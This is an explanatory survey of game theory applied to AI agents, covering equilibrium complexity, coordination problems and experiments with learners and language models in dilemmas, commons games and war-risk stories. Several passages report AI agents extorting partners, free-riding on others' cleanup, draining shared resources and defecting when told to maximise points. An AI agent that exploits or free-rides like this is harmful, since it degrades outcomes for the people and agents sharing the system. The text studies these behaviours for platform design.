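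Even zero-sum games can be hard to solve when they are played by teams. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that finding a close approximation to a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete when two teams of two play each other. Correlated equilibria are harder to find when the game is a tree of moves, because the equivalent payoff table may be exponentially larger than the tree. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) shows that finding one is still no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium.

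Repeating a game can make it easier to solve, at least for two players. To support an agreement, each player needs a threat that holds the other to a low payoff, and can find the harshest such threat by solving a two-player zero-sum game. With three players, two may have to punish the third while randomising independently, so solving a two-player zero-sum game no longer gives the threat.

### Settling for an approximation

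Players might be satisfied with a combination of strategies whose regret is small. If we rescale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, a simple method guarantees a regret of at most ½ in any two-player game. The method starts with any strategy for A, finds B's best response to it, and then finds A's best response to that. B plays its best response, and A tosses a fair coin to choose between its two strategies. Each player then responds as well as possible at least half of the time.

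Researchers lowered the guarantee to 0.3393, where it stayed for fifteen years, and then to ⅓. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, October 2026) lowered it to about 0.3095. OpenAI's Codex proposed and refined the candidate algorithms and developed the proof.

Even this guarantee is too weak for the market-report game. If we divide the payoffs by 4, an agent that abandons mutual cooperation gains only 0.25, so mutual cooperation counts as an approximate equilibrium by this standard. We can solve such a small game exactly, but in a large game, an algorithm with this guarantee could return a cooperative outcome that real agents would abandon at once.

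The prospects are worse for larger groups. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any regret guarantee below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve it. A guarantee of 1 is worthless, since every combination of strategies meets it. The proof assumes that End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time to solve. Recent preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude report refutations of a similar hypothesis about a different problem, but the reported speed-ups are too small to contradict this assumption directly. In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Golowich (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to show that a 2003 method for two players is close to the fastest possible when the allowed regret shrinks as the game grows.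 That result relies on two conjectures, and Deng and colleagues cite a proof by OpenAI of one of them.

All these results concern the hardest games of a given size. Computers solve a two-player metagame with five or ten policies almost instantly, so the main difficulty in using such a metagame is choosing the policies.

### Choosing among equilibria

An economist predicting what people will do can list all the equilibria of a game and say that any of them might occur, but someone building AI agents has to choose how the agents will act. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that if each agent plays its part in the equilibrium that suits it best, the result may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

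Suppose two agents must settle on a data format, and each prefers its own developer's. If they choose the same format, the agent whose developer made it gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0. Wellman and colleagues use these payoffs for two people choosing between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. Agreeing on either format is an equilibrium, but the agents will fail to agree if each insists on its favourite.

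A convention would solve this if both agents had learned the same one, but conventions are less reliable than they seem. When Oesterheld gave the example of Americans keeping right on a path, Filan replied that the rule fails far more often than one would expect, and that people often dodge to the same side several times.

Symmetry can also help, as in the repeated market-report game, where cooperating until betrayed treats both agents alike and is best for both. But in the format game, the only symmetric equilibrium without a shared signal has each agent choosing its own format with probability 3/5. They then fail to match 52% of the time and average only 1.2 each, less than either would get by always giving way to the other. If they instead flip a coin that both can see, using A's format on heads and B's on tails, each averages 2.5 and neither gains by ignoring the coin.

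A *focal point* is an option that stands out for some reason other than its payoffs. For example, both agents might choose the format that comes first in the platform's documentation. But the payoff table doesn't include the documentation, so simplifying the game enough to solve it also removes the information the players need to coordinate. Oesterheld told Filan that many game theorists would find it hard to say anything general about focal points.

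Evolutionary models give a more definite answer. In 1993, Peyton Young suggested looking at where a population spends nearly all its time if its members adapt to each other but occasionally make mistakes. In the two-policy market-report population, just over 1/8 of the agents must err at once to move the population from universal defection to cooperation, and more than 7/8 must err to move it back, so cooperation is the long-run outcome. In the stag hunt, where a hunter needs to be 75% confident that the others will hunt the stag, the long-run outcome is that everyone hunts hares, although they would all prefer the stag.

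This gives a designer a stricter target for repeated games. Cooperation is an equilibrium of the market-report game when the chance of another report is at least 1/3, but mistakes favour it only when that chance is above 1/2. Even then, it could take a very long time for enough agents in a large population to err at once, so a designer would do better to start the platform with plenty of cooperators.

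### Does the theory still tell us anything?

Filan suggested to Oesterheld that both difficulties are reasons to think game theory is overrated. Predicting that players will be in an equilibrium is not very informative if the game has many of them, and players may not find one if equilibria are hard to compute.

On the second point, Oesterheld agreed that players probably won't get it exactly right, but thought they would do something similar, such as trying to respond well to each other. Describing that process accurately is much harder than using Nash equilibrium as a simple model. This is a reasonable defence of the model as a starting point, but it doesn't make the predictions reliable, because in the Traveler's Dilemma nearly responding well is compatible with any quality from 7 down to 0.

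On the first point, Oesterheld replied that the problem is different for AI, because developers must eventually decide how to train their agents and so can't leave the choice of equilibrium open. Developers also have tools that are harder to use with people, such as changing an agent's source code to make a commitment credible. But these tools, like enforceable deals, often add to the equilibria to choose from.

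The theory can be informative without picking out a single outcome. Wellman and colleagues describe a trading competition in which software agents bought far too many supplies. Researchers built metagames for a range of storage costs to see whether raising the cost would fix the problem. Higher costs reduced the purchases, but no reasonable cost reduced them enough. This is useful to know before changing the rules, and finding it out didn't require a precise forecast of every agent's behaviour.

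A designer's task is also easier than a forecaster's in one respect, because checking a proposed equilibrium takes much less work than finding one. If ten different agents each have five strategies, and the proposal gives each agent a single strategy, the designer only has to check 40 deviations, four for each agent, out of almost 9.8 million combinations. If the agents are interchangeable and all use the same strategy, the designer only has to check four. But this check covers only the strategies in the table, and agents built by other developers may use different ones.

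## What AI agents do in these games

The theory predicts that the market-report agents will both defect if they meet only once, but may cooperate if they expect to meet again or can sign a contract. Researchers have tested such predictions on two kinds of AI agent: small programs that learn a game by playing it many times, and language models that read the rules and then choose.

### Learners that put pressure on each other

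Simple learners tend to drift into defection. Tewolde and colleagues cite experiments published by Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites in 1996 as early evidence. Suppose the market-report agents each learn only from their own rewards. B's agent hardly changes from one report to the next, so A's agent earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, and gradually defects more often. B's agent does the same. Their payoffs fall from 3 to 1, but neither learns that its own defections taught the other to defect.

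In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues built learners that calculate how their behaviour will change what their partner learns next, and use this to steer the partner. Such learners can reach mutual cooperation. But *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that the calculation assumes the partner follows a particular learning rule, and that this assumption is inconsistent if the partner is steering too. Other methods avoid the inconsistency by dividing the agents into fast learners and slow learners that watch and shape the fast ones.

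Weis and colleagues got cooperation without either device. Their learners are sequence models, neural networks that predict what comes next from everything that has happened so far, as a language model does with text. They play Prisoner's Dilemmas of 100 rounds. A learner plays another learner in half of these games and a random fixed strategy in the other half. Each fixed strategy is a set of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learner isn't told which kind of opponent it has, so it has to work that out from the play.

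Two training methods led to cooperation between the learners. In one, each agent treated the others as part of its environment, and in the other, an agent simulated how the game might continue before it acted. Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up. The learners ended up defecting when they were told who their opponents were, and also when they played only each other and not the fixed strategies.

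To explain this, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in three steps. They first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to work out its opponent's behavior within a single game and move to a best response, without any change to its network.

Next, they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned *extortion*, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. For example, suppose B's agent cooperates 80% of the time after mutual cooperation, 50% of the time after exploiting A, 30% of the time after A has exploited it, and never after mutual defection. Whatever A does, the long-run averages then satisfy

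$$u_B-1 = 2\,(u_A-1),$$

so B gains twice as much as A over mutual defection. The best A can do is to cooperate every time, which gives it about 2.1 and B about 3.3. An agent that adapts to its opponent will therefore give in.

In the last step, they trained two agents against each other, starting both from extortion strategies. If both agents stuck to B's strategy without adapting, they would soon be defecting forever. But each agent rewards the other for cooperating, and these agents could adapt to that. Both became more cooperative, first within a game and then, as training continued, from one game to the next.

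This also explains why cooperation collapsed in the other two set-ups. Random opponents force the learners to keep adapting, which leaves them open to pressure from each other. A learner that already knows its opponent's strategy does not need to adapt during the game.

The folk theorem allows for this result but doesn't predict it, since permanent defection is also an equilibrium. The result is also in some tension with the theory, because agents that know which round is last should defect from the start. Weis and colleagues used 100 rounds to approximate an endless game and consider this adequate for networks as small as theirs, but more capable agents might learn to exploit the ending.

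Language models can adapt in this way without special training. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studies a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt didn't name the game or describe the opponent's strategy. The experimenters estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity after each sentence of its reasoning. In the 14th round against an opponent that always cooperated, the model became confident that this was the opponent's strategy, and its probability of defecting then rose sharply.

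### Six language models and four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues' *CoopEval* compares repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts using the same agents. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the much older GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a four-level Traveler's Dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, and a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points.

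In games with repetition or reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models saw what had happened in the last three rounds. In games with mediators or contracts, the models wrote the proposals themselves and voted on them. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. A score of 0% is the payoff when every player defects, and 100% is the payoff when every player cooperates.

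| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 32% | not run |
| Reputation, with records of past partners too | 23% | not run |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected nearly every time, as the theory predicts. Earlier studies had found that models trained to reason were less cooperative than others, but in these experiments the models without such training defected too.

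The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common, as in replicator dynamics. Without a mechanism, this drives out GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, and everyone's payoff falls. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it drives out the models that handle the mechanism badly. (Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run the simulation for reputation, because partners change every round and there is no fixed table of payoffs between models.)

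This is good news for a platform designer who expects users to switch to whichever model earns most. But the simulation only covers the six models in the table, so it can't include an agent built to cheat on contracts or exploit a forgiving partner.

### Why equal mechanisms gave unequal results

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation, though the guarantee for reputation is weaker without the fuller records. That weaker guarantee can't explain the differences in results, because the version of reputation with the fuller records did worst.

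A better explanation is that the mechanisms differ in how much confidence an agent needs in the others. It needs none under a well-designed contract or, in a two-player dilemma, with a good mediator, but it needs some when the game is repeated. In Tewolde and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0, while both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. With an 80% chance of another round, an agent should cooperate only if it is at least 25% confident that its partner will cooperate until betrayed. With reputation, the agent must also expect strangers to check its record and interpret it correctly.

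The mechanisms that require less confidence did better, and the models' explanations are consistent with this. Under reputation, 58% of explanations mentioned uncertainty about what the other players intended or would do, more than under any other mechanism.

Mediators and contracts have a further advantage, because one good proposal is enough for the whole group. In the public-goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models managed this only 50–67% of the time. Mediators did slightly worse than contracts because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to them. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that an action was dominant but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". The gap between mediators and contracts closed after selection removed such models.

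Confidence doesn't explain all of the models' behavior. In the games with reputation, they cooperated more when another round was less likely, even though a shorter future gives an agent less reason to protect its record. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, which no sensible reputation rule would recommend.

Part of the trouble may come from how language models react to past defections. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports a trust game in which models saw the last 80 rounds. Most models became much more cooperative when the experimenters replaced most of the real history with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, without changing its length. The accumulated defections, rather than the length of the text, had therefore reduced cooperation. In a large population, a few defectors could have the same effect by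 adding defections to everybody's records.

The evidence on how people react to changing partners is mixed. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave more when only a third party could reward them. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human cooperation fell from 56.1% with fixed partners to 28.5% with shuffled ones. Most of the language models in that study either hardly reacted or cooperated more, and one cooperated in every round under both conditions. So a designer can't assume that a rule that works among people will work among models, or that two models will respond to it the same way.

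### A dilemma with changing stakes

In the *CoopEval* games, a model that always does its share behaves much like one that has calculated that doing so is in its interest. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by varying the stakes. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability $p$.

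An equal split of the target costs each player 20 and leaves 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability $1-p$. Meeting the target is therefore better for a group that wants the highest average payoff if

$$20 > 40(1-p),$$

that is, if the risk is above 50%. (Contributing nothing is still an equilibrium above that level, because no player can reach the target alone.)

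Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five developers (Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite), first in groups of six copies of the same model. Copies of every model except Grok contributed about 20 units each at every positive level of risk. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target in half of the games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

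Four of the five models, all except GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed even at zero risk, when there was nothing to prevent. Caution could explain contributions at 10% risk, but not at zero risk. The four models contributed at zero risk partly because the original instructions never told players what they were trying to achieve. The next table gives average contributions under more neutral wording, and after Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

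| Model | Zero risk, no goal stated | Zero risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating the goal mostly solved the problem at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed a small amount at low risk and its full share at high risk. Poor arithmetic alone does not explain the other models' behavior. When asked separately which plan paid more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk. But in the game, under the original instructions, they contributed almost the same amount at 10% risk as at 90%.

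Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five scripted partners. If the partners never contribute, the target is out of reach, and if they always contribute 4, they reach it by themselves. In both cases the best response is to keep everything, and no model did. A model may reasonably contribute at first to find out how its partners behave. But Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 went on contributing after the outcome was certain, wasting between 8 and 16 units per game. (The display didn't show the running total, so some of this may be bad arithmetic.)

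A rigid habit that works well among copies of one model can fail when a different model joins the group. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target by contributing exactly their share. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. Groups that contributed more than the target required, such as six copies of Grok, could still reach it without that contribution.

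Selection did not reliably help in this game. Two members of the same group face the same pool and risk, so whichever contributes less earns more. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B. At 90% risk, the resulting groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of randomly chosen models. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The mechanisms in *CoopEval* leave the defector itself worse off, which this game doesn't do.

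### Rivers, orchards and hidden rules

Real agents often have to discover the rules while they play. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in such conditions, including the newer GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5. Five agents move around a map and collect apples. They can't talk to each other, and each sees only its own score, but each keeps notes. The map and the hidden rules stay the same for five trials of up to 400 steps, so the agents can learn from experience.

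In the first game, apples grow only while a shared river is fairly clean, and cleaning takes time that an agent could spend collecting apples. The agents must also find out which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste, and there are more than 57 million possible sets of rules. Each team consisted of five copies of one model. Nearly every model improved between the first and second trials, but in nearly all the teams, fewer agents then did most of the cleaning. One agent wrote in its notes that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". The teams of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna cleaned less in later trials and earned less as a result, while the Claude team kept both its cleaning and its earnings high.

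The second game is set in an orchard, where apples grow back faster if more of them remain nearby. No team kept the orchard alive for a whole trial. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, because its agents worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow. But from the third trial on, almost all of them decided that waiting wasn't worthwhile, since the others would take the apples.

Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. In the river game, Claude kept cleaning although two of the others almost stopped. The team did well, but Claude earned much less than it had in a team of its own copies. In the orchard, Claude stopped waiting, and the apples ran out as quickly as they did for the weaker models.

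Game theory explains both outcomes quite well. If nobody cleans the river, Claude gets no apples either, so it may do best to clean even while others benefit more. This is like the one-lane bridge, where a driver who expects the other to go should yield. In the orchard, an agent that waits is mostly leaving apples for its rivals, so the best response to four greedy partners is to eat quickly. The theory doesn't explain as well why five copies of Claude started out patient and then became impatient. The evidence also covers only three sets of hidden rules per game.

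### From games to scientific teamwork

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) asked whether small games can predict how well models do at a more realistic job. They had 41 open models play six games and then work in teams on scientific reports. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence, analysing data and writing up the results. The teams shared one budget, so a team that overspent could leave the others unable to finish.

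They scored each report for accuracy, quality and completeness. The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points, for a model that is one standard deviation above average on a behaviour. The figures control for model size and for scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

| Behaviour in the games | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes more from a shared pool for team production | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |
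| Makes more effort when the weakest member sets the result | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
| Contributes more to its group's public good | −5.2 | +15.1 | −26.8 |
| Takes more from a common resource | −6.5 | +65.1 | +4.3 (uncertain) |
| Takes more from a common resource when others can impose penalties | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |

Only the first behaviour correlates in the same direction with all three measures. In the game that measures it, an agent draws on a shared pool to improve its own work, and the pool has to last for two groups. The scientific teams face a similar situation, which may be why this behaviour is the best predictor.

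The other results don't support the simple idea that models which cooperate in games make better colleagues. Models that contributed more to the public good produced less accurate and less complete reports. The last two rows describe nearly the same behaviour, but the effects on quality are large and opposite. Models that take a lot in one version probably take a lot in the other, so the two effects largely cancel and neither means much alone.

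Kumar and colleagues call their results predictive associations and do not claim that the game behaviour causes the difference. They report 17,388 simulations of teamwork, but each model has only one profile, so the comparison is across just 41 models. The teams also shared a goal, so their task was more a coordination problem than a social dilemma. The games could still be useful for screening, because one pass through all six took about a minute and a half, while a single run of the scientific task took more than ten minutes.

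### Famous games and small changes in wording

Language models' training data includes a lot of writing about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model that defects may be repeating a textbook answer rather than responding to the payoffs. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 small open models on well-known games, changed so that the famous behaviour no longer gives the best payoff.

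In one test by Bin Tareaf, a player could accept a share of 100 points or reject it and get 40. It makes sense to reject any offer below 40, but only the one model with reasoning training did so consistently. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Its cutoff was close to the one people use in the ordinary ultimatum game, where rejecting an offer earns nothing. A third model accepted every offer. In another test, cooperation was the best choice in every round of a repeated dilemma. Qwen3-32B cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in 32% of the final rounds, although it had nothing to gain by defecting.

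Some models reproduce familiar patterns, but memory can't be the whole explanation. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models in repeated-game tournaments had distinct playing styles, which is hard to explain if they were all copying the same literature, though they might have learned different habits from it. Stronger evidence comes from agents that couldn't have read the answer. Weis and colleagues' learners knew only what they had seen in play, and the hidden rules in the river game came from millions of possibilities.

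In a related dispute, critics say that groups of language models that settle on a common name for something may be reproducing published experiments. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that recognising a coordination game doesn't tell an agent which name the group will choose, since that depends on who meets whom. Bin Tareaf's results suggest that both sides are partly right. Five models agreed on the first name in the list from the first meeting. When each agent saw the names in a different order, these models still settled on a name they all favoured, but they took longer and had to negotiate.

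A more serious objection is that the models are sensitive to wording, which a payoff table leaves out. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the instructions, one model's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. Telling another model to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that, among 12,000 pairs of players in five languages, changing the scale of the payoffs shifted cooperation by an amount that depended on the model and the language. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so changing the scale should make no difference.

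Some changes matter less. In Bin Tareaf's tests, presenting the same information in another form had a clear effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 when the content changed. Huynh and colleagues' rewordings hardly affected the average contributions of four of their five models. Even so, a result from one prompt may not hold for another, so *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes varying the description of the actions, the agents' personas and the presentation of the history while keeping the payoffs fixed.

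For someone building a platform, the prompt is part of the agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent of this kind as a language model plus a "harness", the code that writes its prompts and manages its tools and memory. Two firms that use the same model with different harnesses may therefore have put different players into the game.

### Points and real goals

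A model that defects for points might not defect when the outcome is a war. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns AI risks into 1,535 short stories with the structure of simple games, 490 of them Prisoner's Dilemmas. In one, a defence minister must choose between accepting limits on autonomous weapons and accelerating their deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. The story describes the consequences in words.

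Across the Prisoner's Dilemmas, Grok 4.1 Fast cooperated 2% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 98%. GPT-5.2 cooperated 59% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 75% and Gemini 3 Flash 18%. The last three had almost always defected in *CoopEval*, where the instructions told them to maximise points. Cobben and colleagues found little sign in the models' reasoning that they behaved differently because they suspected a test.

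A game theorist can reply that payoffs include everything the agent cares about. If Claude Opus 4.5 gives enough weight to the danger of an accidental war, accepting limits may be its best choice whatever the rival does, and then it isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to use, because a designer who used the payoffs the story seems to imply would have predicted defection and been wrong about most of these models at least some of the time.

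An agent's behaviour also depends on who sets its goal. A firm may tell its agent to maximise the firm's profit, just as *CoopEval* told its agents to maximise their points. If a platform relies on agents cooperating when they have no set goal, its users can undo that with a one-sentence instruction. Mechanisms are less vulnerable to such instructions because they make cooperation profitable. They also helped in the stories. Mediation worked best of those that Cobben and colleagues tried, and such changes improved outcomes by up to 31%.

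### Where the predictions hold

The theory predicts best when an agent knows that it should maximise its own payoff and one action is best whatever the others do. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), eight of nine models defected essentially every time in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, and GPT-4o was again the exception. Some models can also explain why an action is best. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) examines plans that models wrote for auctions in which bidding one's true value is never worse than any other bid. GPT-5 based 55% of its plans mainly on a formal argument for this, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 43% of its plans. In the main experiment, which left out the strongest reasoning models, the share was at most 1.2% in any model family.

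The theory also predicts the direction of some changes. Contracts, mediators and repetition all raised cooperation in *CoopEval*, and selection among the models raised it further. The theory does not predict the size of these increases, and its prediction about the effect of a longer future was wrong for reputation.

When a game has several equilibria, game theory often doesn't predict which one players will reach. In Cobben and colleagues' stag hunts, how often models chose the stag ranged from 20% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 85% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 chose it 31% of the time, and it also had trouble with the stag hunt in *CoopEval*. Neither choice is irrational in itself, so anyone who needs to know what a particular model will do has to test that model.

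Some models also respond to a fact that the payoff table leaves out, namely how much their opponent resembles them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports an experiment that told models how similar their opponent was to them, without changing the payoffs. In a single meeting, an agent that considers only what its choice would cause has no reason to react to this information, but an agent that expects a similar opponent to choose as it does has a reason to cooperate. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity. As similarity rose, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 switched abruptly to full cooperation, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 did so more gradually. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero as similarity increased further.
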